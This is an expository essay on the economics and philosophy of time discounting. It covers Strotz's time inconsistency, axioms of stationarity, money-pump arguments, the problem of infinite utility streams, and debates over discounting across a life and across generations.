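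G can be a hyperbola, such as G(t) = 1/(1 + 0.2t), with t counted in weeks from 1 January. On that day she has the same weights as our hyperbolic discounter, so no experimenter could tell them apart. Both would rather have $110 in eleven weeks than $100 in ten. Ten weeks later, her discount factor for the extra week is still 0.938, so she waits for the $110. The hyperbolic discounter, who counts from the present, now has a factor of 0.833 for that week and takes the $100.

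This is why Rasmusen's plan for his daughter, which uses one discount rate up to 2015 and a lower one afterwards, is consistent. He uses "exponential" more broadly than usual, to mean all discounting by calendar date.

So consistency by itself requires only that the weight she gives at date s to utility at a later date t have the form G(t)/G(s), and the discount rate need not be constant. If the weight must also depend only on the delay t − s, G has to be exponential.

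A calendar-based hyperbola, though, keeps flattening as the years pass. Ten years after the 1 January in our example, the person discounts at only about 0.2 per cent a week, compared with 20 per cent at the start, so she has become very patient about everything, including immediate pleasures. The curve therefore can't describe someone who finds today's pleasures especially tempting every day of her life. And if she has no particular reason to count from that 1 January, it is hard to see why her patience should depend on how long ago it was.

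### Spendthrifts, binders and planners

Strotz described three kinds of people whose discounting leads them to abandon their plans. The first kind never notices the problem. On day 1 she eats 60 ounces of rice and expects to eat 30 the next day, but then she eats 33.3 and has only 16.7 left for the last day. Strotz called her a *spendthrift* because she keeps consuming more than she had planned. He thought of her whenever he heard someone resolve to do something "starting next" week or month. Someone with a very high constant discount rate is not a spendthrift under his definition, even if she consumes almost everything at once, because she planned to.

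The second kind binds herself in advance, which he called *precommitment*. She might leave 20 ounces of rice with a neighbour until day 3. He saw precommitment in savings plans with poor returns, in joining the army and, half seriously, in marriage. He had his own university salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, though he could have used the interest he gave up. The article opens with Odysseus ordering his crew to tie him up, and to add more ropes if he begs for release.

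Binding is less common than one might expect, which Strotz put down to uncertainty. People do not know exactly what they will want or what opportunities they will have, so they will give something up to keep their options open. A person who has left her rice with a neighbour can't use it to feed an unexpected guest.

Binding doesn't make anyone give more weight to the future as a whole, either. The household that locks up its rice still eats 60 of its 110 ounces on the first day. The lock only keeps it from eating day 3's share on day 2. Strotz drew a practical rule from this. He trusted a man in 1955 to weigh his interests in 1960 against his interests in 1970, and would have let him make a binding plan for those years. He worried about commitments that bring pleasure now and costs later, such as buying a used car with nothing to pay for two months.

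The third kind cannot bind herself but knows that she will change her mind, so she picks the best of the plans that she will actually carry out. Strotz called this *consistent planning*, and concluded that she would discount exponentially, at a constant rate equal to her true rate for immediate delays. For the agent with k = 0.2, that rate is 20 per cent a week. Utility a year away would then count for about 0.003 per cent of present utility, although her own discount function gives it nearly 9 per cent.

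That conclusion depends on how much she decides at a time. Strotz's derivation fixes how much she eats over a very short interval and lets her choose only how to spread it within that interval. The answer changes if she decides each day how much to eat. On day 1 she knows that the next day she will eat two thirds of whatever is left. With the utility function in the rice example, this gives her no reason to leave more or less than the spendthrift does, so she also eats 60 ounces and then 33.3, except that the second day's choice doesn't surprise her. If marginal utility falls faster than in the example, she leaves slightly more than the spendthrift, and if it falls more slowly, slightly less. Strotz acknowledged in a footnote that the day-by-day version was a different and more complicated theory, which he had not finished.

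He suspected that nearly everyone is born overvaluing what is close at hand, and that parents and schools teach children to plan as if they discounted at a constant rate. He thought poor Americans were imprudent because they had missed this training. The sociologists he cited on poor people's behaviour had attributed it to the insecurity of low and irregular incomes. He was unconvinced, because insecurity could just as well make people careful, but he had no evidence about anyone's discount function.

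Strotz did not think it was irrational to discount at a changing rate. He wrote that someone in an "intertemporal tussle" has made no obvious mistake unless she fails to take the tussle into account. Both the person who binds herself and the one who plans around her later choices are rational by his standard.

### Stationarity becomes an axiom

Other economists started with conditions on preferences and asked which discount functions fitted them, rather than starting with a discount function and asking whether someone who used it would keep her plans. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had done something similar for risk in the 1940s, by showing that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if she were maximising expected utility.

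The crucial axiom for discounting is *stationarity*, which requires that adding the same delay to both options does not change which one a person prefers. If she prefers $110 in eleven weeks to $100 in ten, she must also prefer $110 in a week to $100 now. Unlike time consistency, stationarity compares choices made on a single occasion, a difference that became important in later work.

Tjalling Koopmans introduced stationarity in 1960 for whole sequences of consumption. Suppose someone prefers one sequence to another. If both now start a period later, with the same consumption inserted at the beginning of each, she must still prefer the first. To see how this leads to a constant rate, suppose that she adds up utilities with weights w₀, w₁, w₂ and so on. Moving a sequence back by one period replaces w₀ with w₁, w₁ with w₂, and so on down the line. This can leave all her preferences unchanged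 only if every weight shrinks in the same proportion, so that w₁ = δw₀, w₂ = δw₁ and so on. Her weights are then 1, δ, δ², …

Callender objects that rationality does not require this version of the axiom. Someone may prefer a three-day menu of fish, vegetables, fish to one of vegetables, fish, vegetables. If both menus start with an extra day of fish, she may switch, because the first now has fish two days in a row, and it seems reasonable to want variety. But this objection concerns how meals on neighbouring days affect each other, and has little to do with the discount rate. She might dislike repetition and still discount each further day of delay by the same proportion.

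Koopmans's proof had some technical flaws. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008) point out in *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice* that his axioms imply an upper limit on utility, which he had not foreseen. This excludes logarithmic utility, which has no upper limit, unless consumption is limited too. Koopmans also argued that axioms of this kind force people to be impatient, which bears on whether a rational agent may refuse to discount.

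Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein (1982) studied the simpler case of a single reward on a single date, such as $110 in a week. Manzini and Mariotti (2007), in *Choice Over Time*, set out the five axioms they used:

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Order | She can compare any two dated rewards, and her preferences never run in a circle |
| Monotonicity | On any given date, she prefers more to less |
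| Continuity | A tiny change in the size or date of a reward never makes its value jump |
| Impatience | She prefers to receive a reward sooner, and does not care when she receives nothing |
| Stationarity | If she is indifferent between two dated rewards, moving both by the same length of time leaves her indifferent |

The first four axioms let us assign every dated reward a number that rises with its size and falls with its delay. They don't require size and delay to have separate effects, so they permit almost any pattern of discounting. Adding stationarity produces the exponential form.

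Suppose she is indifferent between $100 now and $110 in a week, and also between $110 now and $125 in a week. By stationarity, she must be indifferent between $110 in a week and $125 in two weeks, and therefore between $100 now and $125 in two weeks. The waiting times add up, so $125 is worth a two-week wait compared with $100. We can measure every amount by the wait it is worth compared with $100, and she prefers whichever reward has more weeks left after we subtract its delay. Exponential discounting produces the same ranking by multiplying instead of subtracting. If we give $100 a utility of 1, $110 a utility of 1/δ and $125 a utility of 1/δ², and multiply by δ for each week of delay, then $100 now, $110 in a week and $125 in two weeks all have a present value of 1.

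Any δ between 0 and 1 fits the same choices if the utilities are adjusted to match. With δ = 0.9, the utilities are 1, 1.11 and 1.23, and with δ = 0.5, they are 1, 2 and 4. Manzini and Mariotti consider this point important and often neglected, because it means that δ does not measure impatience unless we know the utilities from some other source. Choices between sequences of payments can provide that information. If the utility of nothing is zero and she adds up discounted utilities, she would prefer both $100 now and $110 in a week to $125 now when δ = 0.9, but would prefer the $125 when δ = 0.5.

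Fishburn and Rubinstein assumed impatience, so their theorem does not justify preferring the present. They doubted stationarity as an account of people's psychology and wrote that they knew of "no persuasive argument" for it. They therefore proved a second theorem that replaced stationarity with a weaker axiom, which permits any discount function that declines with delay, including a hyperbola.

If someone is indifferent between $50 now and $100 in five weeks, and between $33.3 now and $100 in ten weeks, the weaker axiom requires her to be indifferent between $50 in ten weeks and $33.3 in five. Our hyperbolic discounter satisfies this requirement, since she values both at $16.7. The axiom lets us separate the effect of delay from the effect of size without fixing the rate at which value falls. On reflection, Manzini and Mariotti do not find it much more compelling than stationarity, which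 they think has no very strong justification, descriptive or normative. Yet Callender found a 2016 textbook that calls Fishburn and Rubinstein's original five axioms "axioms of rationality for time discounting".

### Paying to swap and paying to swap back

A changing discount rate looked irrational because it left people open to exploitation. In the theory of risk, people whose beliefs violate the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose them money. Callender argues that Strotz's theorem gave exponential discounting similar authority, because a trader can make money from someone who predictably reverses her preferences.

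Suppose again that a dollar gives the hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.2 per week one unit of utility, and that she has no other way to borrow. Somebody owes her $100 in ten weeks. A trader offers to replace it with $110 in eleven weeks for a fee of $1, payable now. She values the later payment at $34.4 and the earlier one at $33.3, a difference of $1.04, so she pays. Ten weeks later, the trader offers her $100 immediately if she gives up the $110 and pays a fee of $8. She now values the $110 at $91.7 and would have $92 after the fee, so she accepts. She ends up with the $100 she was already owed, less $9 in fees.

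This could not happen to an exponential discounter. If her weekly factor is 0.9, she prefers the $100 all along, so she turns down the first offer. If it is 0.95, she may pay for the first swap, but then she keeps the $110. Someone with hyperbolic weights tied to calendar dates would also avoid the loss. So the argument counts only against people who discount by delay and at a changing rate.

Callender replies that the trader has to know that the agent will change her mind, and at what prices. People rarely meet anyone who knows this much about them, so she may reasonably ignore the danger. He adds that her discount function might be so close to exponential that she never meets a pair of rewards that would make her switch.

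The trader doesn't need to know much about her, though. If she swaps back, he makes $9. If she doesn't, he has received $101 and owes $110, so he loses $9. Leaving interest aside, he makes money from a crowd of customers if more than half swap back. With smaller fees, he would need a larger share of them to do so. The army recruiters in Strotz's article, who offered new soldiers leave before they had to serve, needed only a rough idea of how most people feel about the near future. Callender's reply shows that exploitation may be rare, but it doesn't explain why being open to exploitation isn't a fault.

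A stronger reply is that she will not pay for the first swap if she foresees the second. Working backwards from week 10, she knows that she would give up the $110 for $100 and pay another $8, so the first swap would only lose her money. She therefore keeps her original $100 and pays nothing. On this view, the victim loses money because she predicts her own behaviour badly, which a hyperbolic discounter need not do.

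Foresight doesn't protect her completely. Suppose she is owed the $110 from the start. She expects to give it up in week 10 and be left with $92 after the fee, which she now values at $30.7. If she were sure she would wait until week 11 for the $110, she would value it at $34.4 now. She will therefore pay up to $3.71 today for a contract that stops her from making the swap. An exponential discounter with the same claim who prefers to wait could keep the $110 without paying anyone. The better the hyperbolic discounter predicts her own behaviour, the more willing she will be to pay for protection against it.

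She might find cheaper protection, since her present and future selves can make bargains or enforceable promises, just as two people who want different things can. A bribe would cost too much. To make waiting worthwhile in week 10, she would have to set aside about $8.33 as an extra payment for that day. Delaying that sum by ten weeks would cost her about $5.56 in present value, and she values the improvement at only $1.04. A penalty is better, because if she promises to forfeit $9 to a friend should she take the $100, she will wait and never have to pay.

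The friend must refuse to renegotiate. In week 10 she would gladly pay $8 to be let off, and a friend who wanted money would accept it. Odysseus told his crew to ignore his later orders for the same reason. She also has to make the deal early. If nobody reliable is available ten weeks ahead, or if she wants to be free to change her mind for a good reason, she must again choose between the $100 and paying for protection.

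The bargaining reply also raises the question of whether the two swaps wrong anybody. Suppose one member of a couple pays a technician $1 to set the office thermostat higher and the other pays $8 to set it back. The technician has $9 and the room is as it was, but neither member of the couple was necessarily irrational, and they only failed to cooperate. Strotz similarly compared one person's life to a family of brothers in which the oldest controls the estate until he dies and the next brother takes over, each with his own favourites. He concluded that it makes no sense to ask what the individual really wants over time, since the one who plans and the one who reconsiders may disagree.

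If we take this comparison literally, exploitation reveals a conflict rather than a mistake. But the agent who ends up with $91 (ignoring the ten weeks between the fees) is the same person who could have had $100. The exploitation argument relies on the further claim, which most people accept, that a person has reason to coordinate with herself that she doesn't have with a stranger. The argument gives someone who cares about her life as a whole a reason to foresee her reversals and prevent them cheaply. It gives her a reason to discount at a constant rate only if she can change how she discounts, or if those other remedies fail.

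Even where the argument succeeds, it doesn't rule out steep discounting. An exponential discounter who halves the weight of her interests for each day of delay will carry out her plans, even if they ruin her within a week. Someone who doesn't discount at all is just as consistent, and so is someone who prefers her pleasures to come later. Jevons and Sidgwick had objected to giving later pleasures less weight, but a discounter they would have called foolish can pass every test in Strotz's article. Strotz himself suggested that anyone who finds all discounting for remoteness irrational must have had a very strict upbringing, which might explain the belief but doesn't show whether it is true.

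## 1960 to 2022: whether a rational agent may discount at all

Consistency does not determine the discount rate, but Jevons, Sidgwick and Ramsey thought that reason favoured zero. From 1960, economists found mathematical reasons to doubt that anyone could apply a zero rate to an endless future. Meanwhile, philosophers looked for arguments for neutrality that would persuade people who did not already find it self-evident.

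### Endless futures

Ramsey had noticed that undiscounted totals for an endless future can't be compared. One unit of utility in every period adds up to infinity, and so do two units. The totals are infinite even for 1, 1, 1, … and 0, 1, 1, …, which differ only in the first period. His own solution, adding up shortfalls from bliss, works only if there is a highest level of enjoyment and plans approach it fast enough.

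A discount factor of 0.9 removes the problem. One unit per period is then worth 10 in total, and two units are worth 20. Any factor below 1 does the same, provided that utility in each period has an upper limit. According to *Intertemporal Social Welfare Functions* on the HET Website, a reference site on the history of economics, Koopmans's 1965 proposal to discount utility gave planners a complete ranking of consumption paths, where undiscounted methods had ranked only some of them.

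On that account discounting is merely useful, but Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, had already proved that a few simple postulates about how an agent ranks endless consumption programmes imply impatience, at least for broad classes of programmes. *Impatience* here means preferring the better of two outcomes to come first. Besides stationarity, he assumed that consumption in one period does not affect the value of consumption in another, that the agent's ranking responds to changes in what she consumes, that there is a best programme and a worst one, and that the ranking is continuous. He did not assume that she adds up utilities, and the number he gave each programme only marks its place in the ranking (HET Website, *The Koopmans Axiomatization*).

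The reasoning is easiest to follow for an agent who adds up weighted utilities across periods. Stationarity forces her weights into the pattern 1, δ, δ² and so on. Continuity means that two programmes have nearly the same value if they differ by at most a tiny amount in every period. An extra thousandth of a unit in every period adds only a hundredth of a unit to her total if δ is 0.9, but an infinite amount if δ is 1. Continuity therefore requires δ to be below 1.

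A temporally neutral agent can reasonably deny that an extra thousandth of a unit in every period for ever is a small improvement. Koopmans's continuity postulate measures the distance between two programmes by the largest gap in any single period, regardless of how long the gap lasts, but an agent who cares about every period equally will also care about its duration. Koopmans's theorem also allows a discount factor δ of 0.999999, so it gives no support to the rates that economists actually use.

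In *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, Diamond (1965) worked out how much impatience follows from several sets of axioms and two ways of measuring how close streams are. His work led to the finding that continuity directly conflicts with two principles that most people find hard to give up. The *Pareto principle* is that one stream is better than another if it is better in at least one period and worse in none. *Equal treatment* is that swapping the utilities of two periods makes a stream neither better nor worse.

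The conflict is easy to see if we count streams as close when they differ only in remote periods. Equal treatment makes the stream 1, 0, 0, 0, … exactly as good as 0, 1, 0, 0, …, as 0, 0, 1, 0, …, and so on. The further we push the 1 into the future, the closer the stream comes to all zeros. Continuity then implies that the original stream is no better than a stream of zeros, which contradicts the Pareto principle. Anyone who measures closeness this way has already decided that remote periods hardly matter, but the conflict remains if closeness depends on the largest one-period gap, as it did for Koopmans.

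In 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra showed that continuity wasn't the culprit. They proved that nobody can assign a number to every endless stream in a way that respects both equal treatment and the Pareto principle. Their proof needs only utilities of 0 and 1:

1. List all the fractions between 0 and 1 in some order, one for each period. For any real number r between 0 and 1, let the stream S(r) have a 1 in every period whose fraction is below r, and a 0 in every other period.
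2. If s is larger than r, then S(s) has all the 1s of S(r) and endlessly many more.
3. Turn one of the 0s in S(r) into a 1, and call the result S⁺(r). By the Pareto principle it is better than S(r).
4. S⁺(r) is still worse than S(s). If the new 1 falls where S(s) has a 0, we can swap it into a period where S(s) has a 1 and S(r) has a 0. By equal treatment the swap changes nothing, and S(s) is now better in endlessly many periods and worse in none.
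5. If every stream had a number, each r would have its own gap on the number line, between the numbers for S(r) and S⁺(r), and no two gaps would overlap. Each gap would contain a fraction that no other gap contained. But there are more real numbers than fractions, so this is impossible.

An agent could still rank the streams without giving them numbers. Lars-Gunnar Svensson had proved in 1980 that a complete ranking of this kind exists. But William Zame and Luc Lauwers later showed that nobody can describe one explicitly, so no agent could use one.

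Equal treatment in these theorems covers only swaps among a finite number of periods. Consider the streams 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, …. Swapping periods 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, and so on for ever turns one into the other, so a neutral agent may want to call them equally good. But if she allows every endless rearrangement, she can also turn 1, 0, 1, 0, … into 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …, since both contain endlessly many 1s and 0s. The new stream is the original with its first 1 replaced by 0, so by the Pareto principle it is worse. She therefore has to restrict the rearrangements she accepts, and if she accepts only finite ones, she cannot use equal treatment to rank the first two streams.

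In 1965, Carl Christian von Weizsäcker and Hiroshi Atsumi proposed *overtaking*, a method that compares running totals instead of final ones. A stream is better if its running total is ahead from some period onwards. Two units per period beat one because the lead keeps growing, and 1, 1, 1, … beats 0, 1, 1, … because it stays one unit ahead. Swapping the amounts in finitely many periods doesn't change a stream's ranking, since the running totals agree once the swapped periods have passed.

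For the alternating streams, the running totals are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, … and 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, …. The stream that starts with 1 is ahead half the time and level the other half, so strict overtaking leaves the pair unranked. A looser version, which requires only that a stream never fall behind for long enough to matter, favours the stream that starts with 1, which looks uncomfortably like rewarding an early start.

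Neither version can rank some other pairs, such as 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, … and 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …. The lead in running total changes hands every period and never exceeds 1. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would value the streams at 9.53 and 9.47 and so prefer the first, but only because she gives later periods less weight, which the neutral agent refuses to do. The neutral agent can accept that her ranking is incomplete. She still knows to avoid any stream that another one beats, and she will rarely face a choice in which the lead changes hands for ever.

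None of this affects a person planning her own life if she expects it to end, because eighty years of utility have a finite total even at a zero discount rate. Humanity may not last forever either. If the chance of extinction is always 0.1 per cent a year, roughly what Stern assumed, then one unit of utility a year for as long as people survive has an expected total of about 1,000, even without pure time preference. But the expected total can be infinite if the annual risk keeps falling towards zero. For example, if the chance of surviving to year t is proportional to 1/t, the expected total is infinite even though humanity is certain to die out eventually.

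### Whether a date can be a reason

Philosophers who favour a zero rate mostly rely on a simpler idea, that when a pain occurs cannot make it matter less. The economist William Nordhaus attributed Stern's refusal to discount well-being to a peculiarly British utilitarian tradition. The Oxford philosopher Mogensen replies in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?* that the view is common among philosophers who reject utilitarianism. John Rawls, perhaps utilitarianism's most prominent critic in the twentieth century, found "no grounds for discounting future well-being" on the basis of pure time preference.

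In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a mildly painful one next Wednesday. He does not believe that Tuesday's pain will hurt less, and when Tuesday comes he will mind it as much as anyone would. Parfit thought this plainly irrational. If the fact that a pain falls on a Tuesday is no reason to choose it over a milder one, it is hard to see why the fact that it comes later should be.

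The man in this example reverses his preference, as a hyperbolic discounter does and an exponential discounter never does. On Monday he prefers agony on Tuesday, but on Tuesday he would pay a lot to wait for Wednesday. We can remove this inconsistency by imagining a woman who gives Tuesday's pains half weight every day of the week, including Tuesdays. She carries out all her plans, but most people would still find her attitude bizarre, so inconsistency can't be the only thing wrong with the man's attitude.

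Nearness also differs from being a Tuesday in that it fades gradually, whereas the weekday sharply separates pains a minute apart. A quasi-hyperbolic discounter, who cuts everything that isn't immediate by the same fraction, is closer to the Tuesday man in this respect than an exponential discounter is. But a gradual distinction can be as arbitrary as a sharp one, as it would be if someone cared a little less about her pains the further north she was when they happened.

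Meghan Sullivan gave the fullest recent case for neutrality in *Time Biases* (2018). One of her arguments starts from the principle that a prudent person wants her life from now on to go as well as possible. Someone who takes a smaller pleasure now over a larger one later prefers the worse of two lives. Jevons argued similarly, and a discounter could answer him by refusing to add up pleasures without weights. It is harder to answer Sullivan this way, because the discounter may well agree that the larger pleasure would make her life go better and still want the smaller one. She then has to deny that prudence is about how well her life goes.

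Sullivan also argued that a prudent person's preferences don't respond to arbitrary differences, and she took this further than most of her allies. Parfit had imagined a patient who wakes up in hospital and can't remember whether he had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or will have one hour of it later today. Nearly everyone would hope to have had the ten hours yesterday, though that means more pain in total. If a pain's position in time never matters, this hope is also a mistake, and Sullivan accepted that it is. Anyone who can't believe this has to explain why it is reasonable to care whether a pain is past or future but not whether it is near or distant.

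Others have questioned whether a preference needs a reason at all. Rosemary Lowry and Martin Peterson argued in 2011 that even if a difference in time gives no reason for a preference, it may be a neutral ground for one, and that we may rationally act on neutral grounds. People can't always justify choosing a favourite number or a blue car, and we don't call them irrational. In a 2009 article, Sharon Street defended even the man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. She thought he seems irrational mainly because we don't imagine him in enough detail. She argued that if his values were coherent, he would violate no standard outside them, because what matters to a person ultimately depends on what that person values.

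Lowry and Peterson's reply works best for ties. If two headaches are equally bad, preferring the later one does no harm and needs no justification. But a discounter accepts a worse headache in order to have it later. If the extra pain is a reason against the later headache and the date is no reason for it, she is acting against the only relevant reason, unlike someone who chooses a blue car. Defending her requires Street's stronger claim that a person's own values decide how much the extra pain counts against the later headache. Anyone who accepts that claim will find pure time preference permissible, but must also permit indifference to pain on future Tuesdays. If the claim is rejected, the arbitrariness argument looks sound for all but the smallest preferences.

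### Weaker ties to a later self

Parfit thought that a person could rationally care less about her distant future, though not because of its date. He held that a person's concern for her own future rests on two psychological relations. *Connectedness* consists of direct links between her mind at two times, such as a memory of an earlier experience, an intention she later carries out, or a lasting belief or character trait. *Continuity* is an overlapping chain of strong connections from each day to the next. A woman of eighty may have few direct connections with herself at twenty and still be fully continuous with her younger self.

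Connectedness comes in degrees and usually weakens over time. Parfit argued that because connectedness is one of a person's reasons for caring about her future, she may care less about times when it will be weaker. Frederick and colleagues thought this the most compelling argument for positive time preference. Strictly speaking, it is not an argument for *pure* time preference, because it gives no reason to discount to someone whose memories and character never change. Parfit described the discount as applying to the weakening of the relation, not to time.

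In 2018 the Cambridge philosopher Arif Ahmed argued that the weakening of psychological connections over time can justify only a kind of discounting that leaves people open to exploitation. He treated these connections like radioactive atoms, each with a fixed chance of breaking in any short period. If they all have the same chance, the share that survives falls by a constant proportion each period, and a person who weights her future by that share discounts exponentially. But the chances differ, since vivid childhood memories outlast the memory of a passing car, and character traits outlast most memories.

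In Ahmed's deliberately extreme illustration, half of a person's connections are memories, of which 50 per cent disappear each day, and half are character traits, of which 20 per cent disappear. Her discount function is the share of today's connections that will be left:

D(T) = ½ × 0.5ᵀ + ½ × 0.8ᵀ

| Days ahead | Memories left | Traits left | Discount function | Value lost by waiting one more day |
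|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 35% |
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 0.65 | 32% |
| 2 | 25% | 64% | 0.445 | 28% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10.7% | 0.054 | 20% |

Her discount rate at any delay is the average rate at which the connections that have lasted that long are breaking. The fragile connections break first, so the rate falls as the delay grows. Ahmed proved that this happens for any mixture of connections unless they all break at the same rate. So if she discounts by delay in the same way every day, she will reverse some of her preferences.

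Suppose she expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday someone offers her 28.5 extra units on Thursday in exchange for 20 on Wednesday. She counts a Thursday unit as 0.716 of a Wednesday unit, which makes the 28.5 worth 20.4, so she accepts. By Wednesday morning she counts a Thursday unit as only 0.65 of a Wednesday unit, so she agrees to give up 29 units on Thursday for 19 that day. She ends up with 59 units on Wednesday and 59.5 on Thursday, which leaves her worse off on both days than if she had refused both trades.

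Ahmed added that foresight would not save her. In the case of the trader who sold one payment date for another, he could make his second offer only if his customer had accepted the first, so the customer could protect herself by refusing the first. Here the agent gets the Wednesday offer whatever she does on Monday, and she will accept it either way. If she refuses on Monday, she ends up with 79 and 31 units, which on Monday she likes even less than 59 and 59.5. She can avoid this only by binding herself in advance.

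Adding continuity, which doesn't fade, makes Parfit's problem worse. Suppose a person gives half of her concern to continuity, which she is sure will last, and half to connections that all break at a rate of 20 per cent a day. If she cared only about connectedness, she would discount exponentially. With continuity added, her weights for today, tomorrow and the day after are 1, 0.9 and 0.82, so her concern falls by 10 per cent over the first day and about 9 per cent over the second. Continuity acts like a connection that never breaks, and any mixture of connections that break and connections that don't gives a falling discount rate.

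She could instead weight each future day by the probability that she will still be continuous with the person who lives through it. Her discounting might then be exponential. But this weighting only accounts for the risk that she won't survive, and it gives her no reason to discount a day she is certain to reach.

Ahmed considered two ways of resisting the argument. First, a person who became steadily more patient as she aged could have a falling discount rate without ever reversing her preferences, as with the weights tied to calendar dates in Strotz's theory. Ahmed doubted that reason could require this. It also doesn't fit Parfit's view, because he held that only her connections to herself a week later should affect how much she discounts that week, and these may be just as strong in 2017 as they were in 2016. Second, she might know nothing about the different kinds of connection and estimate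 that they all fade at one constant rate. Ahmed replied that if weaker connections justify less concern, they should do so for better-informed people too, and all she would need to know is that character traits tend to outlast everyday memories.

A more promising response is to accept the reversals. Ahmed counts them against a person because he assumes that her Monday self has a reason to cooperate with her Wednesday self that she lacks with a stranger. Parfit's theory weakens this assumption. If a later self is partly like another person, a conflict between the two is partly like a conflict between two people, neither of whom has to be irrational. Over a few days, though, a person's connections to herself are almost complete, so she can hardly treat next Wednesday's self as a stranger, and she can't use Parfit's argument to explain why she would take $100 today instead of $110 in a week.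 Any discounting the argument justifies is mainly over delays of many years.

### Other people's futures

*Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible than across* (2019), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues that discounting is easier to defend within one life than across generations. It compares time preference to caring about the Knicks, a New York basketball team. Neither has much of a justification, but a utilitarian who wants to satisfy people's preferences must count a fan's wish for a victory and so, within one life, must also count her wish to have it sooner. When the benefits and burdens fall on different generations, no single person's preferences cover both, so this defence of discounting no longer applies.

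In "Against the Social Discount Rate" (1992), Tyler Cowen and Parfit attacked the *social discount rate*, the rate at which governments discount effects on later people. At 5 per cent a year, one death now counts for as much as 39 billion deaths in 500 years. They argued that the usual defences of such a rate confuse time with something that tends to accompany it. Predictions about the distant future are less likely to come true, but their likelihood doesn't fall at a constant rate, and a disaster is just as bad if it was hard to predict. If later people will be richer, we can give less weight to benefits for the rich, which also gives the right answer if some later people are poor. People can invest money and earn a return, but they can't invest the enjoyment they would have got from a valley that has been replaced by an airport. And if most voters care little about the future, that doesn't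 show they are right to care so little.

Kenneth Arrow worried about the sacrifices that neutrality would demand. Mogensen reports his calculation that without pure time preference the present generation should save at least two thirds of its income, which Arrow called "an incredible and unacceptable strain". (In Ramsey's savings problem, the answer is two thirds when δ is zero and η is 1.5.) Parfit and Cowen replied that we should then limit how much any generation has to give up. Such a limit protects present people directly, whereas a discount rate protects them by treating later people's suffering as if it were minor, even when preventing it would take almost no sacrifice.

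The defence that Mogensen takes most seriously appeals to family ties. The people of the next generation are our children, or our nephews and nieces, and those born later are more and more distant relatives. Common-sense morality allows a person to care more about her children than about strangers, and less about her great-grandchildren than about her children. Mogensen calls this *discounting for kinship*. It doesn't imply that later people have a lower moral status. Mogensen points out that he cares more about his wife than about anybody else without thinking that everyone should. Time is only a proxy for kinship here, as it is for connectedness in Parfit's argument.

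One of Parfit's two objections to a discount for kinship was that special relationships make no difference when we inflict grave harm, so the discount couldn't apply to something like lethal pollution. Mogensen finds this hard to believe. It may be right to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but most of us think the case against doing so is much stronger if the one is your own child.

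Parfit also observed that a discount based on kinship has to level off. Kinship adds to the concern we owe everybody, so once that extra concern has faded, our descendants should still count for as much as living strangers. A constant rate would keep reducing their weight below that level. At 1.5 per cent a year, the figure Nordhaus used, one person alive now would count for as much as 1,710 descendants living 500 years from now, though few people would put one relative ahead of 1,710 living strangers. If the discount function levels off at a minimum above zero, it has the same shape as Ahmed's mixture of breaking and unbreaking connections, and the discount rate falls towards zero.

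For a single person, a falling discount rate leads to preference reversals. Mogensen doesn't think such reversals matter for a society, since the people who would abandon a plan are not the people who made it. Today's parents favour their children over their grandchildren, and the grandchildren's own parents will later favour them in turn, but neither generation has contradicted itself. Ramsey ruled out falling rates by assuming that successive generations share one system of preferences, and Mogensen's argument gives a reason to drop that assumption.

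Mogensen adds two difficulties of his own. A Norwegian deciding whether to help poor people in Bangladesh today or protect their descendants from floods may be related to neither group, so kinship would give her no reason to discount. And because people have different relatives, kinship gives no single rate for a government or a climate treaty to use. His solution is to ask what all living people have reason to do together. Suppose Hiroko's son, Nadezhda's daughter and a stranger to both families are drowning, and the two mothers can save exactly two of them, but only by acting jointly. Neither woman has any reason to prefer the other's child to the stranger, yet together they have most reason to save their own two children. Similarly, everyone who will ever be born is a descendant of people alive now, and humanity as a whole has closer ties to the next generation than to later ones.

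Reasons may not combine like this outside a rescue. Each mother can help save the other's child in return for help with her own, but the people who would bear the costs of a climate treaty are often not those whose children it would protect. Mogensen leaves open whether humanity is the kind of group that can have reasons, and how such reasons would affect what any one member should do.

Even if Mogensen is right, the result differs greatly from ordinary discounting. He thinks it plausible that, leaving aside the risk of extinction, the weight on later generations should never fall below 1/500. With that floor, ten thousand future generations as large as ours would together count at least twenty times as much as the present one. Most of the discount is also optional. We let parents buy their child an expensive present instead of giving the money to children in extreme poverty, but we don't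 require them to, and Mogensen thinks morality requires only a much weaker partiality.

Nearness in time may also matter in itself when other people's lives are at stake. Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, argues that nearness always strengthens some duties, including the duty to save lives. He imagines a person trapped for life in a bunker who can disarm only one of two missiles. One will kill the 5,000 inhabitants of a town in five days, and the other will kill the 6,000 inhabitants of a different town in seventy years. Many people to whom Lloyd described the case thought she should save the 5,000.

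Pigou might have blamed their intuition on a poor view of distant things. Lloyd replies that they need not picture the two towns differently, since we can stipulate that life will hardly change in seventy years and that the inhabitants of both will be equally unfamiliar to the person in the bunker. To explain the intuition, he compares nearness in time with family, friendship and nationality, which many philosophers believe can strengthen a duty. But friends owe each other more because they share a life, and strangers who live in the same decade have much less in common. Mogensen considers that bond too weak to support a significant discount.

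The evidence about what people believe is mixed. In a 2003 survey by Shane Frederick, 64 per cent of respondents considered a death from pollution 100 years from now as bad as one next year. Lloyd answers that two deaths can be equally bad even if our duty to prevent one of them is stronger. When Frederick asked how many lives a programme would have to save 100 years from now to be as good as saving 100 this year, the median answer was 324. He warned that respondents may have taken the question to imply that future lives should count for less, and may have doubted that the distant rescue would happen.

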